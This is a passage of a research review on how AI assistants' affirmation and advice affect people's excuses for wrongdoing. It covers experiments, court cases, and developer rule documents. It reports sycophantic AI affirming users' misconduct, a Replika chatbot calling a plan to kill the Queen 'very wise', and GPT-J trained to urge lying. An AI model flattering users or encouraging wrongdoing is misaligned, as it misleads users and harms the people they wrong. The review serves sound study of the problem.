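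The study therefore gives good evidence that vague instructions increase cheating. It leaves open how much of the increase comes from a quieter conscience.

### Blaming AI for one's own acts

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) reports three experiments, with 1,259 participants in total, that used written scenarios to examine how people judge themselves when an AI system has played a part in what they did.

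In the most informative one, 587 Americans read about someone dividing $10 with an anonymous partner. Half of them judged a selfish division, in which the person kept $8. Some imagined that they had made this choice themselves, and others read that a person called Riley had made it. Beforehand, an AI system called Delphi, which gives moral verdicts on short questions, had called the division either ethical or unethical. Participants rated the conduct from −50, the worst score, to 50:

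| Delphi's verdict | Rating of oneself | Rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more mildly when Delphi had approved, but they judged Riley more harshly. If they had considered Delphi's verdict a good reason, they should have judged Riley more mildly too. The difference suggests that they used the verdict to excuse themselves but did not accept it as an excuse for anyone else.

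Dong and Bocian did not test a version in which Delphi gave neutral advice, so it is unclear whether approval made people feel better or disapproval made them feel worse. They also did not compare Delphi with a human adviser, and people might use a friend's approval in the same way.

In another experiment, 391 people imagined that they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving car to an "Assertive" mode and that the car had hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves less harshly than Alex, with ratings of −32.6 and −36.0. They also rated the car's agency slightly higher when the car was their own (3.9 compared with 3.5 on a seven-point scale). But people also judged themselves more favourably than Alex when a car in "Chill" mode avoided an accident and there was nothing to excuse, so part of the gap may be ordinary self-favouring.

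People may extend this leniency to others like themselves. In the remaining experiment, 281 participants judged a man or a woman who had kept $8. When Delphi had approved the choice, participants rated members of their own gender at −0.5 and members of the other at −7.6. When no AI was involved, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6, respectively.

Dong and Bocian conclude that people assign responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. None of the experiments measured responsibility directly. The car experiment used ratings of agency as a stand-in, asking, for example, how well the car could feel what was happening around it. In the Delphi experiments, the researchers inferred the shift in responsibility from how harshly participants judged the human. The participants were also only imagining misconduct, so they had no real guilt to relieve.

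Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes a study by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed AI systems more when they thought the systems had humanlike minds. If that finding holds, an assistant that converses like a person may be easier to blame than an ordinary expenses program.

### Whether other people accept the excuse

The employee may also have to explain herself to her manager. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to test how an audience responds. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting scheme. Most first read advice from another participant or from GPT-4 to make either the selfish choice or the generous one.

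A representative sample of 633 Americans then acted as evaluators. They learned what each person had chosen, what the advice had recommended and who had written it. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent cost the other person three. On average, they spent the following amounts on punishing the selfish choice:

| Advice received | From a human | From GPT-4 |
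|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish person who had received no advice. Advice to be selfish reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a human or an AI had given it. The reduction was small, saving the selfish person about 13 pence out of £4. Advice to be generous increased the punishment, because the person had ignored a better suggestion.

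The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When someone had followed selfish advice, a human adviser received 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. This difference was too small to show up in the punishments, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

The result seems to conflict with the ratings of Riley, who fared worse when Delphi approved. The punishment experiment is probably the better guide to how an audience behaves, because its evaluators judged real choices and paid for their judgements. However, its decision-makers had not sought advice. A manager may be less patient with an employee who asked an assistant for permission, and neither experiment tested whether seeking advice makes a difference.

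*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that working with AI can increase the responsibility people assign to a human. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank team that had made a mistake in processing loans. The team consisted of either two people or one person and an AI system. In some versions the mistake was serious, such as discrimination against applicants, and in one it was a filing error. Participants were not told which team member had caused the mistake.

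In the last experiment, participants imagined either that they belonged to the team or that someone called Jo did. They divided responsibility on a scale where 100 meant that they, or Jo, were fully responsible:

| Partner | Responsibility assigned to oneself | Responsibility assigned to Jo |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| Human colleague | 45.3 | 55.1 |

The human received about 10 more points when the partner was an AI system. The difference was roughly 7 to 14 points in the other three experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, because people see an AI system as less free than a human to decide what to do. Ratings of autonomy accounted for part of the difference in the experiment that measured it. Ratings of the partner's mental capacities did not explain the effect, which fits poorly with the idea that a humanlike mind makes AI easy to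 blame. The experiments were not preregistered, and all concerned bank loans.

This is still compatible with the view that AI provides an excuse, because every participant compared one partner with another and nobody judged a person who had acted alone. People paired with AI still assigned about 44 of the 100 points to the machine. An AI partner may therefore reduce a person's sense of responsibility compared with working alone, but by less than a human colleague would. Leib and colleagues found a small difference in responsibility ratings that points in the same direction.

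The results are harder to reconcile with Dong and Bocian's account. Participants assigned less responsibility to themselves than to Jo, but the gap was 8.5 points with an AI partner and 9.8 points with a human one. If AI gave people more room for self-serving judgements, the gap should have been larger with an AI partner.

The loan scenarios also differ from most cases in which people want an excuse. An employee who charges a dinner with a friend to the firm, for example, knows that it was their own idea. Participants in the loan scenarios had no reason to think that they had done anything wrong, and nobody knew who had made the mistake.

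### When the excuse works

The excuse "I only set a goal" probably helps the employee most before the act, when she can ask for the money without spelling out the fraud. It could also protect her afterward because, as Rahwan notes, investigators cannot tell from a log of the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently. But a manager who cannot prove intent may still blame her, and none of the experiments on audiences tested this excuse.

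Saying "it advised me" can lead other people to blame her less if the assistant recommended the claim and they know it did. The benefit is probably modest, and citing a human adviser would help her just as much. If the assistant warned her and she filed the claim anyway, she is better off not mentioning the conversation, since people punish selfishness more when it goes against good advice.

"We did it together" is probably the weakest excuse to offer other people, because they tend to see the human as the one who was free to decide. It may still comfort an employee who would otherwise take all the blame herself. Testing that would require comparing people who did wrong alone with people who did the same thing with an assistant, and measuring their guilt both before and after the act.

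## What AI justifications do to the people who receive them

After an employee has charged a £90 dinner to her firm, an assistant's answer can affect what she thinks of the claim, whether she intends to put it right, and what she does next time. One of these can change without the others. She might decide the claim was fair but still repay the money to avoid a row, or still think it was wrong and file another. Researchers know most about the effects on judgement and least about the effects on conduct, which is the main concern in the argument about assistants.

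### Feeling in the right and making amends

The main evidence on judgements and amends comes from three experiments by Cheng and colleagues (studies 2a, 2b and 3). In studies 2a and 2b, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. Reddit readers had condemned all four authors, but GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants, who did not know the readers' verdict, saw a reply that either affirmed what the author had done or took the readers' side. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions from the author's point of view.

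In study 3, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions and others to one that disapproved. The endorsing version affirmed people about as often as leading commercial models do. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts partly because people can change their minds about these more easily and partly to spare participants distress.

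Everyone rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report the differences between the groups both in points and as percentages, which is enough to work out roughly what the averages were:

| Study | In the right, after disapproval | In the right, after affirmation | Willing to repair, after disapproval | Willing to repair, after affirmation |
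|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (imagined conflict) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 2b (imagined conflict) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 (live chat about a real conflict) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The live chat had the smallest effects. The gap in feeling in the right was 1.04 points, compared with 2.04 in study 2a, and the gap in willingness to repair was 0.49 points, compared with 1.45.

Yet affirmed participants felt about equally right in all three studies. The gap shrank because people who heard disapproval of their own conduct still rated themselves just above the middle of the scale, whereas those playing a Reddit author rated themselves lower. People may defend their own actions harder than a stranger's, or the conflicts they remembered may have been less clearly their fault.

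Willingness to repair the relationship followed a different pattern, in that it was similar across studies after disapproval but stayed higher after affirmation when the conflict was real. Someone who believes she was right may still apologize because she wants to keep the friendship.

It is easy to say that one is willing to apologize, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at the letters participants wrote to the other person. In this exploratory analysis, 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproving answers and 50% after affirming ones. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes participants in the live chat writing such letters. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour. But a letter written for researchers is easier to write than one the other person will read, and a participant who has just been told why she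 was wrong can copy most of her apology from that answer.

Approval seems to matter more than friendliness. In study 2a, Cheng and colleagues compared replies in a warm, human-like tone with replies in a machine-like one and found no detectable difference in either outcome. Affirming replies mentioned the other person and his point of view less often, so the researchers suggest that these replies work by narrowing the user's attention to herself. In Bandura's terms, the user would be losing sight of her victim. However, this analysis compared the text of the replies and did not measure what participants were thinking.

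### The missing neutral answer

Because these experiments compared approval only with disapproval, the results measure the distance between two pushes in opposite directions:

gap = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

In the live chat, people whose actions the assistant affirmed felt 1.04 points more in the right than people whose actions it disapproved of. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. Affirmation might have made people a full point surer of themselves, or it might have had no effect while disapproval made the other group less sure. In the second case, the experiment would mainly show that an assistant can persuade people that they were wrong, which is a more encouraging finding.

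Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the omission. Neutral replies would have been hard to write because people tended to take them as approval, but a group that talked to no assistant would have avoided this problem.

The whole gap matters if the employee would otherwise have asked a blunt colleague, because the assistant's approval replaces the colleague's disapproval. If she would have asked nobody, only the part that comes from the assistant's approval matters.

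*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* helps to separate the effect of affirmation from that of disapproval. In its longest study, 1,364 people were split into four groups for three weeks. Three groups talked every other day to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, and the fourth talked to none. People with the affirming assistant felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. This suggests that disapproval could account for a good deal of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But participants also discussed careers and everyday habits, which often involved no wrongdoing to excuse.

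The same researchers ran a separate study with 1,099 people that dealt only with conflicts. Compared with a neutral assistant, an affirming one did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective after one conversation. This weakens the explanation that affirming answers discourage apologies by focusing people on themselves, since that should have made perspective-taking worse. However, a person can understand how a friend feels and still decide not to apologize.

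Affirmation had some effects when the comparison was neutral. In a study of 592 people, those who had talked to an affirming assistant were more likely to feel they had discussed their situation enough. They also expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. The differences were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations. During the three-week study, people also reported stronger intentions to act on the affirming assistant's advice.

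The feeling of having talked enough could contribute to wrongdoing even if the assistant changes nobody's mind. An employee who considers the dinner settled has less reason to mention it to a colleague, who might have told her to withdraw the claim. The study did not measure whether people later had fewer such conversations, and the affirming assistant did not reduce the time people spent with others over the three weeks.

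In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the experiments. In the letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that approving answers make people less willing to make amends, but says that questions of method remain. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the main objection, that popular online comments and expert answers are a poor guide to how people respond in everyday life, where people also flatter one another.

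Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that they chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI systems as neutral outsiders. They leave open whether friends and relatives would answer more like the models. The exchange concerns how often assistants affirm users compared with how often people do, so it does not address the missing neutral group.

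### Source, objectivity and warnings

In Cheng and colleagues' study 2b, identical replies influenced people about as much whether they seemed to come from a human or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply's quality higher, but the label made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Affirming replies had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Perceived objectivity therefore seemed to matter, but the researchers did not control who saw the adviser as objective. A participant who was already sure of herself may have called the adviser objective because it agreed with her.

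A later experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, used labels to change people's view of the assistant directly. In it, 2,610 people talked with an affirming chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The first version of the banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had been shown to damage relationships and well-being.

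The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as slightly less objective (by 0.11 standard deviations), but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. If people found the chatbot's approval persuasive because they believed it was objective, weakening that belief should have made the approval less persuasive. But the warnings weakened the belief so little that any effect on people's judgements would have been hard to detect.

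The warnings may also have worked slightly better than the paper's title implies. The researchers decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For how much people felt they were in the right, the 95% confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible.

Every participant in the experiment talked to the same affirming chatbot, so the experiment cannot confirm that affirmation has an effect. The results do hint at how such an effect might persist despite a warning, since the labels did not change how understood and cared for people felt. The researchers cite earlier work showing that insincere compliments can influence people who recognize them as insincere.

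### Judging what other people have done

People who become more lenient about wrongdoing in general may also become more lenient about their own. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot can shift moral judgements for two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler.

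After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change their minds without telling them. It argued for leniency if they had given a rating above 5 and for strictness if they had given one below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

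The arguments for leniency closely resemble techniques of neutralization. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to bring up the offender's motives, the pressure of the situation, how reversible the consequences were, and what could put things right. Offenders can use pressure to deny responsibility and reversible consequences to deny injury.

Forty-seven people also rated the acts two weeks later. Their average ratings were:

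| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift towards leniency was half a point on a nine-point scale and was no smaller after two weeks. The shift towards strictness was more than twice as large, so the chatbot was at least as effective at removing excuses as at supplying them.

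The two-week result is less certain than the immediate one. The chatbot argued for leniency only when the first rating was high, and some of those ratings would have fallen anyway, because an unusually high rating is partly chance and a second rating tends to be closer to the person's average. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that people had rated highly before a neutral conversation. Those ratings held steady at first, which supports an immediate effect of the arguments. But over the next two weeks they fell too, while the ratings after persuasion stayed down.

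Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. It also means that the ratings untouched by persuasion were moving closer to the persuaded ones. Measuring how much of the effect lasted would require comparing the two sets of ratings over the whole period, but the reported tests split that period in two.

Participants also rated how much punishment each offender deserved, and the arguments for leniency did not significantly change those ratings. Someone who thought the manager's favouritism less wrong would presumably want less punishment for it. The researchers reply that the chatbot argued only about immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Five minutes of argument may also have changed how people used the scale more than what they valued.

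Participants in the experiment judged strangers' conduct, so they had no guilt to relieve and nothing to gain from leniency. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an employee who is judging her own expense claim and may need much less persuading.

### Lying for money after reading advice

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) measured behavior in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*. They first paid 367 people to write advice for someone who would roll a die in private and report the number for money. Some writers earned a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. The researchers used these texts to train GPT-J, an early open-source language model, to write both kinds of advice. After independent coders checked that the advice was clear and coherent, the researchers selected 20 texts encouraging honesty and 20 encouraging dishonesty from the human writers, and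 the same number of each from the model.

Another 1,817 people took part in the die-roll task. They earned 50 pence for a reported one and £3 for a six, although the researchers paid only one in ten of them, chosen at random. Most read one of the texts first, and a comparison group read nothing. Among participants who did not know whether a human or an AI system had written their advice, the results were:

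| Advice | Average number reported | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, by AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Honest, by a human | 3.92 | 19% |
| Dishonest, by AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Dishonest, by a human | 4.58 | 39% |

Honest reports would average 3.5, with 17% sixes, so people lied somewhat even without advice. If everyone had claimed a six, the average would have risen by 2.5. People without advice took about 19% of that possible gain:

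(3.98 − 3.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.19

Dishonest advice from the AI system raised the share to about 44%, more than doubling the amount of lying. Honest advice made no detectable difference.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one included a group that received no advice. Comparison with that group shows that the dishonest advice accounted for the whole difference between the effects of honest and dishonest advice. The same may not hold when people discuss a quarrel. A person reporting a die roll already knows what honesty requires and learns nothing from a reminder, but someone who has quarrelled with a friend may not know that she was at fault until another person points it out.

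Participants who were told that an algorithm had written their dishonest advice reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who were not told. When the uninformed participants guessed whether a human or a machine had written their text, they were right half the time, no better than chance.

After the task, participants who knew the source of their advice rated, from 0 to 100, how justifiable it is to report a number higher than the one rolled. The average was 41 after dishonest advice and 28 after honest advice. Those who read dishonest advice also thought such lying was more common and more appropriate. These answers fit the view that the advice worked as a justification. But participants answered after reporting their rolls, so, as Leib and colleagues note, they may have been excusing a lie they had already told.

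People did not shift much responsibility onto their adviser. On a scale from 0 (they were fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), the average rating was 28, and about the same for human and AI advisers. If the ratings are sincere, the advice made lying easier for people who still considered themselves mostly responsible for the lie.

Dishonest advice could have influenced people in several ways. Advice to report a high number may give reasons, but it also recommends the lie and may suggest that other people would tell it. Hillenbrand and Verrina removed this last influence by showing everyone how others had behaved, and in their experiments excuses alone barely changed average giving. The two results are compatible if people in the die-roll task responded mainly to the recommendation or to what it implied about others.

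GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far weaker than today's assistants, which could write more persuasive advice and fit it to the reader. But humans trained GPT-J to encourage lying, which a commercial assistant might decline to do, and they picked out the best of its texts. The participants also had not asked for advice. Some of these differences could make the effect larger today and others could make it smaller, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how a current assistant would affect the employee with her expense form.

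### Reasons or permission

An assistant can give the employee a reason, such as that the firm will never miss £90, or just give her permission by telling her to go ahead. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (titled *Justification optional* in the journal version), tested whether reasons add anything. In May 2023, they presented 1,269 people with a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice before judging whether it was right to push him.

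The advice recommended either pushing or not pushing. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others saw the same recommendation with an argument for it. Krügel and colleagues attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had written it in December 2022, or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the share of participants who judged it right to push the stranger:

| Advice and stated source | With an argument | Without an argument |
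|---|---|---|
| Push, from a moral adviser | 75% | 78% |
| Push, from ChatGPT | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push, from a moral adviser | 18% | 19% |
| Don't push, from ChatGPT | 27% | 23% |

The recommendation strongly affected participants' judgments, but adding an argument had no detectable effect. When the advice came from ChatGPT, judgments differed by 43 percentage points between the two recommendations with arguments and by 54 points without them. Most people ordinarily judge it wrong to push the stranger, so a single sentence in favour of pushing, without an argument, was enough to move participants well away from the usual answer.

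Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing two bad options welcome advice because it lets somebody else decide. They add that people may follow the advice first and find it convincing afterwards. Participants who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.3 out of 6 if it came with an argument and 3.5 if it didn't. The argument may therefore have made people more comfortable with their judgement without changing which judgement they reached.

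If this finding held for real wrongdoing, an assistant that says only "Go ahead and submit it" could affect the employee's decision as much as one that writes her three reasons. Counts of affirming answers would then be more informative than they seem, since an answer could have the effect of a neutralization without containing one. The better arguments of newer models would also matter less.

There are good reasons to doubt that the finding carries over to the employee. The dilemma has respectable arguments on both sides, and a participant told to push can easily work out for herself that five lives outweigh one, so giving her that argument adds little. The employee has no such dilemma, because she knows that the claim is against the rules and that she would profit from it. She may need an actual reason before she can think of it as an exception. The experiment tested how people reach a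 judgement, not how they ease a guilty conscience, because nobody in it had done anything wrong or stood to gain.

Participants could also see advice given without reasons as the opinion of someone who had thought the matter through. Such permission implies that reasons exist, as a serious scholar's opinion did for Pascal's Jesuit.

Researchers could adapt the die-roll task to separate the effect of reasons from that of permission. One group would read a bare recommendation to report a high number, another an excuse without a recommendation, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the effect comes mostly from permission, the first and third groups should lie to a similar extent, and more than the other two.

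### Real conversations and court cases

Experiments can isolate a cause, but they use small sums of money, mild quarrels and hypothetical trolley problems. To look for harm in real use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, used automated methods in *Who's in Charge?* to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for cases that risked distorting a user's view of reality, replacing the user's values with the assistant's, or leading the user to act against their own values.

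Severe risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgement on a third person whose side it had not heard. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, which fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where participants preferred affirming answers.

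The study counts risks to the user's own judgement, so it does not measure how often Claude excused wrongdoing. A message that ends a friendship may be cruel or overdue, and the transcript rarely shows which. It also cannot show what the user would have written without help. The low rate still matters because even a rare pattern affects many people when an assistant has millions of users.

Prosecutions sometimes reveal more about what a user went on to do. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Brett Dadig with stalking and threatening women in several states. The indictment alleges that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend. It alleges he also said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue a podcast in which he talked about women, because the "haters" it attracted would help him make money. If this is true, ChatGPT treated other people's objections as a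 sign of success, which resembles the condemnation of the condemners. But these are allegations, and his account of what ChatGPT told him may leave out how he asked.

Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was very wise. The English court had these messages when it sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

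The chatbot approved of Chail's plan without giving a reason, but he already had his own, which was revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. Before he joined the app, he had applied for military jobs to try to get close to the royal family. The judge found that he had become psychotic. The chatbot replied after he had formed his plan and before he acted on it, so its approval could have strengthened his resolve, but the messages cannot show whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

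## What refusal rules cover and how current models behave

AI developers write rules about what their assistants should refuse, and some publish them. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's are in a constitution for its assistant, Claude. One hypothesis is that refusal rules mainly cover the means of doing harm, such as a forged document, and don't cover most justifications for it. If so, an assistant could follow every refusal rule and still tell an employee who is thinking of taking £90 from her firm that the firm will never miss it.

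### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the new version is organized: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar". The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users are unchanged. Earlier versions are therefore still a reasonable guide to most of the rules, though not to their exact wording.

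The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour and a separate rule against sycophancy, both listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The word "encouraging" matters because an assistant can encourage a fraud without helping to carry it out. But the rule applies only to illicit conduct. The man who pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed probably broke no law, and neither did the user who announced a pregnancy in front of a grieving sister-in-law. The overview to a later version lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" as one of OpenAI's goals (OpenAI, 2025), and most everyday wrongs are not that serious either.

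OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model should not use its own view of right and wrong to decide which instructions to obey. An assistant that disapproves of a lawful lie would therefore need a reason other than its disapproval to refuse to help with it.

The new Spec is stricter when a model acts for the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The user's instruction is vague, like the "maximize profit" setting in the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but OpenAI does not treat vagueness as permission to lie. Mowshowitz also notes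 a new instruction that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

He complains that several rules already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. The airline example has this weakness because inventing a death is plainly a lie told to get money. It gives little guidance on whether an assistant may call an old friend a "business contact" on an expense form.

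OpenAI gives users much more freedom to ask for ideas and arguments. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, states that no idea is off limits for discussion, although a model should refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default under the new version. Users can explicitly request a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one by guessing what they would like to hear.

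This distinction applies to AI-supplied justifications. An employee who asks for three reasons to charge her dinner to the firm has asked for one side, and the assistant may give it. If she asks whether the expense is acceptable, the assistant should not answer with the same three reasons just because she seems to be hoping for them.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) relies more on judgement. It absolutely prohibits only a few extreme things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and otherwise asks Claude to weigh the costs and benefits of helping. The considerations include how likely and severe the harm is, whether Claude would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information, and what the user has revealed about her intentions. For example, Claude should help a user who asks how to reset a bank password, but not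 if she adds that the account is her grandmother's and that she plans to steal from it.

They also ask Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not deceiving other people on a client's behalf. This covers wrongs too small or private for the law to address. For example, a user who wants a message that will keep his girlfriend believing he is unemployed is asking Claude to help deceive her.

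Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to flatter people. They also hold it to a high standard of honesty, but only for sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, so arguing a side or writing a persuasive essay on request does not count as lying. They list two signs of an overcautious assistant, among others: lecturing people who have not asked for moral advice and assuming bad intentions on little evidence.

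### Means and justifications

Much in both documents supports the hypothesis. Their firmest prohibitions concern dangerous capabilities, instructions receive more scrutiny than ideas, and both developers allow one-sided writing when a user asks for it. A person who wants a list of excuses is more likely to get it than one who wants a forged form.

The hypothesis fails for justifications that are themselves part of the wrongdoing. On an expense form, the euphemism "relationship-building dinner" is also the means of getting the money. If the assistant knows the dinner was with an old friend, the rules against helping with fraud or deceiving third parties apply to the phrase as much as to the form. They would not obviously apply if the employee used it only to describe the evening to herself.

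OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour also covers encouragement. An assistant that tells someone to go ahead with a fraud breaches the rule even if it gives no practical help. For wrongdoing that is legal, the rules that apply are those on honesty and flattery, which restrict what an assistant may say but don't require it to refuse.

Limiting the means also does less to prevent everyday wrongdoing than catastrophic wrongdoing. Few people know how to build a bomb, so refusing to explain how may prevent one from being built. An employee already knows how to fill in an expense form, so refusing to do it for her delays her by about five minutes. She may lack a reason to think the claim is acceptable, but a developer that concentrates on means would be withholding help with the form, which she needs less.

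The developers still have good grounds for this emphasis. A detailed bomb recipe has few innocent uses, but people want arguments for wrongdoing for many honest purposes. A novelist needs them for a dishonest character, a compliance officer for a training course, and a defence lawyer for a client. Refusing all such requests would burden many people to withhold arguments that most wrongdoers could write themselves.

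### Reusing a supervisor's signature

One statement that Cheng and colleagues gave the models came from someone who had pasted a former supervisor's signature onto university work. A version of this case shows how the rules apply to different requests about the same act. Suppose a master's student needs a supervisor to sign an ethics form. Her supervisor has moved to another university, but she has his signature on an old form and wants to copy it onto the new one. She has told the assistant all this but has not asked her supervisor.

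Neither document discusses the case, so the answers in the table are inferences from the general rules.

| Request | Rule that applies | Answer it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Make the forgery | Do not help with illicit behaviour or deceive third parties | Decline, and offer to help her get a valid signature |
| Write the covering email | The same, because the email would present the form as signed | Decline that email, and offer one explaining that he has left |
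| Say that it is fine | Be honest and do not flatter | Answer the question, and tell her that it is not fine |
| List the reasons people give for doing it | Discuss ideas freely | Give the list without endorsing it |
| Write an essay defending it | One-sided writing is allowed on explicit request | Usually write it, with more caution if she means to use it to go ahead |

Whether an assistant has reason to refuse to write the covering email depends on what the student has told it. "Please find attached my signed ethics form" is an ordinary sentence, and an assistant that had been told nothing about the signature would write it. Once the student has explained her plan, writing the sentence means helping her lie to the ethics committee. Refusal has a limited effect, though, because she can open a new conversation and leave the explanation out.

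If she asks whether copying the signature is fine, the assistant has nothing to refuse. It can answer fully and tell her that the committee relies on the signature as evidence that a supervisor has read her plans. A reply such as "You're only trying to keep your research on schedule" would look helpful but break the rule against flattery. The right answer also depends on the facts. If the supervisor had written that she could reuse his signature, the assistant should tell her that she has his permission and suggest checking whether the university accepts it.

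The list of reasons would contain familiar techniques of neutralization, such as denying the injury ("he would have signed it anyway"), blaming circumstances ("the university should have found me a new supervisor") and making an advantageous comparison ("other students invent their data"). An assistant that describes these as reasons people give is not claiming that any of them is good, but the student can still adopt one, much as Sykes and Matza's delinquents quoted sociology in their own defence. The assistant could reduce this risk by explaining what is wrong with each reason, but neither developer clearly requires it to.

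The essay is the hardest of the five. The rules about persuasive writing allow the assistant to write it, because the student has asked for one side and knows she is getting it. But under OpenAI's rule about encouraging illicit behaviour, an essay urging her to do what she has just said she plans to do looks like encouragement. Anthropic's approach would depend on her apparent purpose. An essay for a seminar on research bureaucracy is harmless, and a student already facing a disciplinary panel is entitled to help with her defence. An essay she wants to settle her nerves before sending the form is close to a pure neutralization. She may not say which she wants, and both developers discourage assistants from assuming the worst.

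Assistants are therefore least likely to refuse the requests that would produce the most elaborate justifications. This gap may matter less than it seems, because there is little evidence so far that giving people reasons influences them more than simply giving them permission. If permission is the main influence, the most important request is "say that it is fine", which the rules on honesty and flattery cover directly. The gap is more serious if people need a real argument before they can break a rule they accept.

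### Flattery and preaching

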